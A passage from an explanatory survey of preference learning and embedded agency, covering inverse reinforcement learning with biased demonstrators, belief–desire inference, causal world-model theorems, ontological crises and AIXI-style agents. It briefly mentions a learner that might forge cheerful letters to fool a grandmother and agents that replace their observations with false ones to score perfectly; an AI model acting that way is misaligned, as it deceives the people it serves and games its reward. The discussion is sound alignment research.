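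A small error in the observed policy can be worse still. If the walker uses the near exit 50.1 per cent of the time, a learner that records 49.9 per cent infers the opposite preference. The scale ignores the size of rewards, so this counts as a complete reversal. The mistake matters little if he is nearly indifferent, but it could matter a lot if he has a strong preference and is too tired to act on it.

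These are all worst cases, and simple assumptions about the reward can make the errors much smaller. For example, if R(near) is known to be 0, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the walker's is 0.89 infers 2.71 instead of 2.77. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions may help, but the learner then has to be sure that the true one is among them. More data cannot replace such assumptions because, as Villin and colleagues point out, no number of demonstrations removes the error caused by a mistaken demonstrator.

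### Modelling biases

One way to reduce these errors is to build known biases into the behavioural model. Most IRL methods model people as discounting rewards by the same factor at every step, and so never changing their plans just because time has passed. As Skalse and Abate note, a large body of research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate rewards.

Suppose a woman divides each reward by 1 plus the number of steps until she gets it. A doughnut has a reward of 6, and a meal at a vegetarian café has a reward of 11. One doughnut shop is two steps away. A second is three steps away, on the road to the café, which is one step further. At the start, the café is worth 11/5, or 2.2, and the nearer doughnut shop is worth 6/3, or 2, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 5.5, so she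 goes in.

A learner that assumes consistent discounting can't explain why someone who wanted a doughnut would walk past the nearer shop. It has to treat her walk as noise or conclude that she prefers the doughnuts at the second shop. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) built a learner that infers a person's preferences together with any hyperbolic discounting or false beliefs that could explain her choices. People shown the same choices also explained them by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. The learner avoids the impossibility result because its designers limited it in advance to a few kinds of planner.

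Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021) simulated people with many different biases. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than if it had learned nothing. But it could sometimes infer more from a person whose bias it knew than from a rational person, because a bias can make behaviour depend on details of the reward that don't affect the best policy.

Some biases are difficult to detect even when the rewards are known. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modelled drivers who plan as if only some of the objects on the road existed. A driver tends to notice an object if ignoring it would lead to a bad plan, but she may also have a general tendency to overlook certain kinds of object, such as ice. They simulated 1,000 such drivers on small grids and tried to infer each driver's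 tendencies from 125 drives. Their estimates of the tendency to ignore traffic cones were more accurate than those for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers nearly always took account of one, whatever their tendency, so their behaviour revealed little about it.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's bias from data, using a neural network as the planner. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids with biases such as impatience or overconfidence. In one version, the learner trained the planner on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in new tasks. In the other, the learner had no known rewards, so it started with a nearly optimal planner and adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit the behaviour. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the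 network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Both versions also needed an assumption that didn't come from the behaviour, either the known rewards or the nearly optimal starting point.

In 2022 Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan addressed repeated mistakes. The Boltzmann model treats each mistake as independent, so after the walker has used the near exit ten evenings in a row, it still predicts the far exit with 90 per cent probability on the next. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, giving better policies higher probability, and update these probabilities as the person acts. After a few evenings at the near exit, policies that favour it become more probable. In a cooperative cooking game, this method predicted people's behaviour about as well as models trained on much more human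 data. However, it starts from a known reward function, so it does not show how to infer what a person wants.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Someone new to a streaming service, for example, may try several genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences without seeing how much she enjoys each film.

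They first assume only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The learner can then recommend whichever genre she watched last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret exceeds hers by at most 1, so it improves as she does. But it may never discover the rest of her preferences. If she watches only thrillers from the start, no method of inference can tell whether she likes all genres equally or enjoys only thrillers, because her regret is zero in both cases.

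The learner can do better if her choices follow the Boltzmann model and her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. It can then infer the rewards from how often she watches each genre. If she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, the logarithms of the shares give scores of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, up to an added constant. Her early experiments distort the shares, but their influence fades. If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the total error in the learner's estimates grows no faster than that either, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error per choice shrinks to zero. She must try every genre at least once, and the guarantee is weaker if she hardly ever watches one. The paper proves these results but doesn't test them on people.

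Experience doesn't help as much if people misjudge it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose repeatedly between options that succeed or fail by chance. Suppose a diner has a good meal 60 per cent of the time at one restaurant and 40 per cent at another, but remembers half of her bad meals as good. She then remembers 80 per cent of her meals at the first and 70 per cent at the second as good, just as an unbiased diner would in a town where those were the true rates. If the two diners start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way, they make the same choices with the same probabilities. A learner that sees only where they eat can never tell which of them is biased.

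Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the diner already believes. If she ignores bad meals at a restaurant she trusts, she may keep going there forever, even if it is the worse restaurant. An assistant could detect this by arranging a run of bad meals there. An unbiased diner would eventually leave, while a biased one who was confident enough at the start would probably stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that the test can be made arbitrarily reliable by lengthening the run. But the test is unpleasant for the diner, and it can fail to detect a bias that doesn't depend on her beliefs. It is an open question whether a learner could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

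### What the learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative, and compare the problem with David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be. In the example of the woman who stopped for a doughnut, even a correct model of her rewards and how she discounts them doesn't determine whether helping her means getting her to the café or letting her choose at the doughnut shop. That depends on whether her plan or her later choice counts as her real preference.

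People judge each other's mistakes all the time, though, and often agree. If a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it, nobody concludes that she wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and since their theorem also applies to human observers, they infer that people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. A learner might pick up these assumptions by asking people what they regard as mistakes. But answering a question is also behaviour, so the learner has to assume that people who say they made a mistake usually did. This assumption seems modest in the chess player's case, but it is less helpful with the doughnut, where people may disagree with each other or with what they themselves said yesterday.

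The learner could also look at how the agent makes its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, matching his bet instead of folding. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both of these opposite rewards. If Alice were a program, the learner could check in her code whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose. Even then, the learner would have to know what the variables in the code stand for, which is much harder to establish in a human brain.

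Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to look for. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choices can follow from social rules as well as preferences. He discussed the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If they follow a moral code against confessing, an observer may conclude that they care about each other, when each may care only about his own sentence. A planner could include this code, but an assistant that treated the code as a bias and helped one prisoner confess would have misunderstood him.

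In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that people construct their preferences from values, which may be impossible to weigh on a single scale, so a reward function leaves out much of what matters. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role that the people affected could agree on. A tutoring system, for example, would aim to be a good tutor, even when a student would rather have the answers. This makes the normative assumptions explicit, so people can argue about them, instead of leaving them inside a behavioural model. But the tutor still has to interpret a student's behaviour to judge whether she keeps asking for the answers because she is lazy, confused or short of time.

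## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

The student who keeps asking her tutor for the answers may also want to learn, but believe that reading answers is the quickest way. Most methods so far assume that the observed agent knows how its environment works, so they treat every choice as evidence about preferences. An agent with false beliefs then seems to want whatever its mistakes lead to. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a motorway as the customer's address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, and a learner that assumed the map was correct would infer that the drone wanted to leave it there.

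Even a precise record of choices does not separate what an agent wants from what it believes. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs a woman 1 unit of utility, getting wet costs her w, and she thinks it will rain with probability p. Taking the umbrella is then better by pw − 1. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a coefficient of 1 and takes it on 69 per cent of days, pw − 1 must equal ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.8, so pw is 1.8. She may think rain 90 per cent likely and mind getting wet a little (w = 2), or think it 6 per cent likely and hate getting wet (w = 30). If she then reads a reliable forecast giving a 30 per cent chance of rain, she is better off by 0.4 without the umbrella in the first case and by 8 with it in the second.

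### Inferring both at once

People separate beliefs from desires all the time, and in 2011 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how they do it. Participants watched animations of a hungry student crossing a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. He could see the near spot from the start, but a building hid the far one. In one animation, he walked past a Korean truck in the near spot, looked round the building, saw a Lebanese truck and went back to the Korean one. Participants rated how much he liked each kind of food and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The natural conclusion is that he liked Mexican food best and was hoping to find the Mexican truck, although it never appeared in the animation.

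The researchers' model reaches this conclusion by Bayesian inference over pairs of belief and desire. In a simplified version, the student has one of six rankings of the three trucks and expects the far spot to hold the Mexican truck, the Lebanese truck or nothing, which makes 18 equally likely pairs. Going to look makes sense only if he expects a truck he likes better than the Korean one. Turning back makes sense only if he likes Korean food better than Lebanese. Both decisions make sense only if he ranks Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third, and expects the Mexican truck. If he makes the sensible choice nine times in ten at each decision, the probability of this pair rises from 6 to 40 per cent, and no other pair gets above 5 per cent.

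The first decision alone would leave six pairs tied, including one in which he wants Lebanese food and expects to find it. The second decision breaks the tie because he has just seen the Lebanese truck, so the learner no longer has to infer what he believes.

The full model's inferences correlated strongly with the participants' average ratings, more so for desires than for beliefs. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were did worse. These comparisons test whether the model's inferences match people's, but not whether either are correct, since the animated student had no real preferences to check them against. The model also has to assume what the student can see from each point and that he plans sensibly, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result still applies.

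### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

A learner that already knows what an agent wants can work out what it believes. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition decides which one works. Suppose the agent is an AI system that scores 1 for each cured patient and 0 otherwise. Treatment A helps only patients with the condition, and treatment B only those without it. In a simulation, a researcher gives patients the condition with probability α, tells the system so, and slowly raises α from 0. The system prescribes B until α reaches 0.4 and then switches to A. At the switch, the two treatments must have the same expected utility:

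0.4 × a = 0.6 × b

Here a is the chance, implied by the system's choices, that A cures a patient with the condition, and b is the implied chance that B cures a patient without it. The system therefore treats A as 1.5 times as effective as B. To find a and b individually, the researcher can give every patient the condition and make B cure a known share of them. If the system switches to B when that share passes 60 per cent, a is 0.6, so b is 0.4.

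The lottery method in the first section used the known probabilities of Sam's ticket to infer a utility from his point of indifference. This method does the reverse and infers a probability from a known utility, so if we are wrong about the utility, we will also be wrong about the system's beliefs. Suppose B has side effects, and the system values a cure by B two thirds as much as a cure by A. Then 0.4 × a = 0.6 × 2/3 × b, so the same switch at 0.4 means that the system considers the treatments equally effective.

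Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this method into a general theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it also predicts what happens when someone intervenes and sets a variable from outside. Smoke normally indicates fire, but not when someone makes it with a smoke machine. The theorem concerns an agent that knows which intervention is in force and responds with a policy whose regret is at most δ. If the agent can do this for every intervention in a large family, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility, including variables it can't observe. The model is exact when δ is zero, and its error grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

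If someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will respond to a cold room by making it colder. An agent that kept the room warm after any such rewiring would have to track what each part does. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some other treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, she has to know how that treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

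Besides a known utility, the theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the variables that determine its utility. This excludes most robots and game players, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop the condition. The medical example meets it if we treat whether each drug would work as a fact about the patient that holds before anyone chooses. The theorem also excludes rare, finely tuned environments. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of the outcomes and not their average, an agent that maximises expected utility ignores that variable, so we can't learn anything about it from the agent's choices. Finally, the theorem shows that someone could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's policies, not that the model exists as a distinct part of the agent.

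### Agents with many goals

Changing an agent's goals can be as informative as changing its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take a goal as an input and can observe the full state of their environment. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The option it tries first is evidence of which one it is more likely to achieve. A learner that sets many such either-or goals can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

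Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the error in the learner's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.22 for an agent that succeeds a tenth as often. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about its environment if it can attempt long enough goals. For nearly perfect agents and large n, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent with n = 101 is 0.014, which is more than P itself, so the agent may not have learnt that the event can happen.

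The behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about its environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal whatever those probabilities are. They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the recovered models, but the models' average error still fell roughly as 1/√n.

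The recovered model describes the true environment because the proof assumes that the agent succeeds in it. To recover what the agent believes, the learner has to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model. The drone with the wrong map would satisfy only the second assumption.

Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, IRL derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. Savage's theorem, mentioned in the first section, derives utilities and probabilities together, but it requires the agent's preferences over all possible acts and strong assumptions about rationality. It may also assign a definite goal and model to an agent that acts at random.

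### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

An observer can rarely watch an agent under every intervention. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict from records of a single environment. They generously assume that the observer knows the agent's utility, that the agent chooses what is best according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the observed environment.

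In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, X and Y. X cures 60 per cent of patients and Y cures 40 per cent. Two fifths of patients have blood pressure at a certain level, and among them X cures everyone and Y cures half. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes blood pressure at this level. Nothing changes for the two fifths who would have had this level anyway, and they put X ahead by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. But nobody has seen how the other three fifths respond to either treatment at the new level. The AI's model may imply that X would cure all of them and Y none, or the reverse. The AI's estimate of X's cure rate minus Y's can therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

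Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds can't be tightened without more information. If 90 per cent of patients had already had the new blood pressure, the remaining 10 per cent could have moved the gap by at most 0.1 in either direction, which would often be too little to change the AI's choice. Records from other environments can also narrow the range.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's model of the observed environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. The AI may also have learnt an idea of health that differs from the measured one. If it counts at least 90 per cent of measured recoveries as recoveries, the gap lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas are related, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so the records are useless for prediction.

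The records are equally useless if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any action, however much data there is from the old environment. Even in the old environment, an observer can't infer some of the AI's beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if it would have led to the same expected outcome had she belonged to another group. Any record of behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes all its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer can never show from behaviour alone that it believes otherwise.

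### When agent and learner use different concepts

All these methods describe the agent's beliefs and goals in variables that the learner has chosen, such as trucks, treatments and blood pressure. But people value things in their own models of the world, as the researcher John Wentworth pointed out in a 2020 post on the pointers problem. Suppose a grandmother wants her grandchildren abroad to be happy. She never observes their happiness directly, and she cares about the happiness itself, not her estimate of it. A learner that treated her reward as a function of what she sees might forge cheerful letters from them. To do better, it must find whatever in its own model corresponds to happiness in hers. The learner therefore needs her model as well as her reward function, but Wentworth's argument doesn't provide a way to match her model to its own.

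In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a way to give AI systems goals about things they can't see. The designer writes a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent learns a model of its environment, looks for structures in the model that fit the description, and computes its utility from those. Hibbard thinks people do something similar. When his dogs are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his mental model, in which they are resting in the kitchen.

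In Hibbard's worked example, the environment consists of three on-off variables that repeat a seven-step cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of disruption at each step. The agent can see two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The designer has described the third only as the variable that the agent doesn't observe. The agent could also replace its own observations with false ones. Other researchers had argued that agents rewarded on the basis of their observations would do this to give themselves perfect scores. Hibbard's agent leaves its observations alone, because false ones would make it lose track of the third variable.

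This removes one reason for an agent to deceive itself, at least in such simple cases, but the designer must still find a way to match descriptions to structures, which Hibbard assumes some algorithm can do. If the environment had two unobserved variables, or none, the description would not identify a single variable, and the agent would have to give up or keep searching.

A match can also fail when the agent improves its model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

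De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and to assign the new state the expected utility of that distribution. He chooses this translation together with one in the opposite direction, so that each model matches the other as closely as possible in what the agent would observe and what its actions would do. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The best translation maps the new ends to the old ends, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The agent's goal therefore remains the right end, as one would expect.

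Other goals don't translate as neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same method would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five and about 0.5 to the middle one. It isn't obvious whether that is what the agent "really" wanted, even though the procedure gives an answer. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

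A learner could apply the same idea to a person, treating her model as the old one and its own as the new one, but it would first have to infer her model. It would also need to know that a good translation exists. Wentworth and David Lorell have studied this problem in their work on natural latents. According to Levine, they give conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that can be translated into each other. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. But a person and a learner often make different predictions. Suppose a man drinks nothing but juice for a week to clear toxins from his body, and the learner's medical model contains no such toxins. The learner could help him keep to the juice, or it could decide that he wants to be healthy and suggest that he eat a meal.

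## How embedded agency challenges the separation of agent and environment

The methods described so far treat the observed agent as separate from its environment, but real agents are part of the world they act on. A person's brain runs on the food she buys, and a robot's processor warms the room around it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent that is separate from its environment "dualistic" and compares it to a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. An embedded agent has to pursue its goals from inside the environment.

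### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The best-known dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. At each step it sends an action a to the environment and receives an observation o and a reward r. It doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. If m is the last step, its action at step k is

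aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = sum of 2^(−length(q)) over all programs q that answer the actions a₁…aₘ with o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Each q is a program for a possible environment, and every extra bit of length halves its weight. W is the total weight of the programs that would respond to these actions with exactly these observations and rewards. Because the series starts at step 1, W excludes programs that conflict with what AIXI has already seen. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The alternating sums and maxima evaluate plans from the last step backwards. Each Σ sums over everything the environment might send, and each max assumes that AIXI will choose its best action at that point. Argmax then selects the action with the highest value.

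Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the past. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The other is 12 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left scores 4 × 1 = 4, right scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI presses left.

No computer can run AIXI. Doing so would require knowing the output of every program, including programs that run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify those. For the same reason, AIXI gives no weight to any world that contains it. A program for such a world would have to calculate AIXI's actions to determine what happens next, which no program can do.

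Limiting AIXI's computing resources doesn't enable it to model a world that contains it. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a version of AIXI's predictor that considers only short programs that run for at most t steps per turn. Running all of them takes the predictor more than t steps per turn. Simulating any world that contains the predictor must also take more than t steps per turn, so none of the programs it considers can describe such a world.

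AIXI might still predict such a world well. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, its total prediction error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount. But when the true world is not among AIXI's candidate hypotheses, this guarantee doesn't extend to estimates of causes or of hidden variables, such as a person's reward function. A learner whose hypotheses all describe a person wrongly may therefore predict her next action well and still misjudge what she wants.

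### Four marks of an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to the rest of the environment. These features overlap. They are mainly interested in how such an agent could reason well, but each feature also makes the agent's preferences harder to infer.

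Without well-defined channels, the learner may misjudge which options the agent has. In a game that Soares calls Heating Up, a box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent can break in and take all ten, but only after a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. A learner that counts only commands to the box as actions assumes that the agent can take either one prize or ten. When the agent takes one, the learner concludes that the agent doesn't want more. But if the calculation would have overheated the agent, the agent never had the option of taking ten. The learner misses this because the heat comes from the agent's thinking, which the usual model doesn't count as an action.

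An agent that is smaller than its world can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose a woman inherits a safe and a note saying that the code is the larger prime factor of a 600-digit number. The note determines the code, but no computer she can use will find it. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what she knows, so it treats her as knowing the code. A learner that relies on this theory would have to conclude from the unopened safe that she doesn't want what is in it. To avoid this mistake, the learner needs a theory of how people reason about consequences they haven't worked out. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt at such a theory.

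The problem gets worse when the learner is much more capable than the agent. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler, who may want things that make no sense in an adult's picture of the world. An adult who chose the right questions could also make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

An agent that reasons about itself may consider its own later behaviour when it makes a choice. Someone who loves biscuits may decide not to buy a packet because she knows she would finish it in one evening. An agent may also trust its future self too much. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares show that an agent in one logical model can put off an important task forever, because it reasons that it can always do the task later. A learner that watched this agent would conclude that the agent didn't care about the task.

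If the agent can also modify itself, its goals may change. A learner that pooled records of its behaviour from before and after the change would infer a mixture of preferences that the agent never had at any one time. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between an agent keeping its own goals and building a successor that shares them, because they treat the agent's future self as another part of the environment.

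Finally, an agent made of parts may not have a single preference ordering. Suppose three parts of a system rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and decide by majority vote. The system chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, by two votes to one each time. A comparison model would give all three options the same score, although every part has a clear ranking. Parts can also pursue subgoals. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a subsystem that only tries to make money. A learner that watched the agent while this subsystem was in charge might infer that the agent wanted money for its own sake, when only the subsystem did.

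### The five-and-ten problem

To infer a preference from a choice, the learner compares what the agent took with what it could have taken. The five-and-ten problem shows that the value of an untaken option is hard to define for an agent that knows its own behaviour. The agent can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note, and it wants as much money as possible. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the 10. To evaluate the 5, it needs

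P(gets 5 | takes 5) = P(gets 5 and takes 5) / P(takes 5) = 0/0

which is undefined.

Using logical proof instead of probability can make the agent choose wrongly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and the 10 if it runs out of time. Although one would expect it to take the 10, with enough time it always takes the 5, because it finds a proof of "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

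- Suppose S has a proof. The program will find it and take the 5.
- The program then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program doesn't take the 10. So if S has a proof, S is true.
- The program can prove all this itself. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. So S does have a proof, and the program takes the 5.

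More time to think won't correct this mistake, because the program's own choice makes S true. Adding uncertainty often doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The value of going right is then defined but low, because the agent expects to be insane if it does so. If this is its only reason for going left, something has gone wrong.

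The agent could also occasionally choose an option at random. This gives it real evidence, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. A security guard might gain from a single theft that nobody could have foreseen, but an employer who is a good judge of character wouldn't hire a guard who routinely steals.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that existing theories don't explain how anyone evaluates an option they know they will reject. They don't predict that real AI systems will fail at such choices, and people have no trouble taking the 10.

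### The view from outside

An outside observer who knows the rules can avoid the 0/0 by imagining a different program in the agent's place and seeing that taking the 10 would have paid 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is easy only because the observer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and making that division is most of the difficulty. IRL makes the same division when it assumes known transition probabilities for every action, including those the agent never takes.

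But the learner also needs to know what the agent expected from the 10. If it sees the program take the 5, it might wrongly conclude that the program prefers less money or falsely believes that the 10 is worthless. The program wants more money, and its belief that it gets 0 if it takes the 10 is true in the logical sense. The fault is in how the program uses this belief to choose, so the learner should attribute the fault to the planner.

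The observer must also decide whether to imagine changing one action or the agent's whole policy. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she can show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. She draws a low card and hides it. Bob says 1/2, so she loses 25 cents. Showing the card would have cost her nothing, so an observer who imagines changing only this action might conclude that she would pay 25 cents for privacy.

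However, Bob is good at predicting Alice. If her policy were to show low cards, he would know that any hidden card was high, and she would lose a dollar whenever she drew a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while always hiding her card costs 25 cents. Her choice is therefore what we would expect if she only wanted to save money.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes that embedded AI systems should model themselves, partly to avoid being predictable to other agents. Unpredictability would probably also make their preferences harder to infer.

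### Formal models of embedded agents

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the separation altogether. They first moved the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can alter both. In the full version, the environment also runs the program, so the agent has only as much computing power as the environment provides. The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = sum over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

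Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t, and ρ is the probability of that content given what came before. The function u assigns a utility to the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one doesn't maximize over actions or distinguish them from observations. After the first step, everything follows from how the environment works. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the process that produced π₁, such as a programmer, makes a genuine choice.

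IRL needs a record of actions, which this model does not provide. The agent also need not represent the utility function. In one example, the environment is a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, and the agent is a pattern of cells. Utility is 1 while a certain part of the pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. A learner that saw the pattern avoid threats might infer that it wants to survive. But the learner would have inferred the standard by which someone selected the pattern, and the pattern itself may contain nothing that corresponds to a preference. The pattern may also move away from its original cells, so the learner could end up watching the wrong ones.

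Soares objects that the model requires a distribution ρ that already describes our beliefs about the world, so it doesn't explain how an embedded agent could learn about its world. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer outside reality.

A smaller change is to keep AIXI but have it predict its own actions in the same way as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this variant joint AIXI. It treats the whole history of actions, observations and rewards as one sequence. They analysed it mathematically in an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. AIXI learns this pattern, but for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct next reward does not converge to 1. Joint AIXI weights each explanation partly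 by how well it predicts the actions, so an explanation that predicts them well can gain weight even if it predicts the rewards badly.

No computer program could produce these troublesome sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI itself ever would. They also prove that joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic, computable environment correctly, whatever the actions, if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, because a program may stop without producing another symbol. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

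A preference learner could also try to do without a boundary, by predicting a person's movements and their effects as one sequence. The negative result suggests that if the person's choices are more complex than anything the learner considers, they might prevent it from learning even a simple environment.

In 2015, researchers at MIRI described Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that can belong to one of the worlds it considers. It consults an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. If every definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it requires unlimited computing power.

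### Agents that meet agents like themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study how agents interact with others like themselves, such as copies of the same AI model, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, which include its own behaviour. It updates these probabilities on its own actions as well as its observations, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

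The prisoner's dilemma changes when one prisoner believes the other may reason as he does. Suppose each prisoner gets 1 year if neither confesses and 5 years if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 10 years. One prisoner thinks there is an even chance that the other reasons exactly as he does and will make the same choice. Otherwise, he expects the other to toss a coin. If he stays silent, he estimates a 75 per cent chance that the other does too, so he expects 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25 years. If he confesses, he estimates only a 25 per cent chance that the other stays silent, so he expects 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years. He therefore stays silent, although he cares only about his own sentence.

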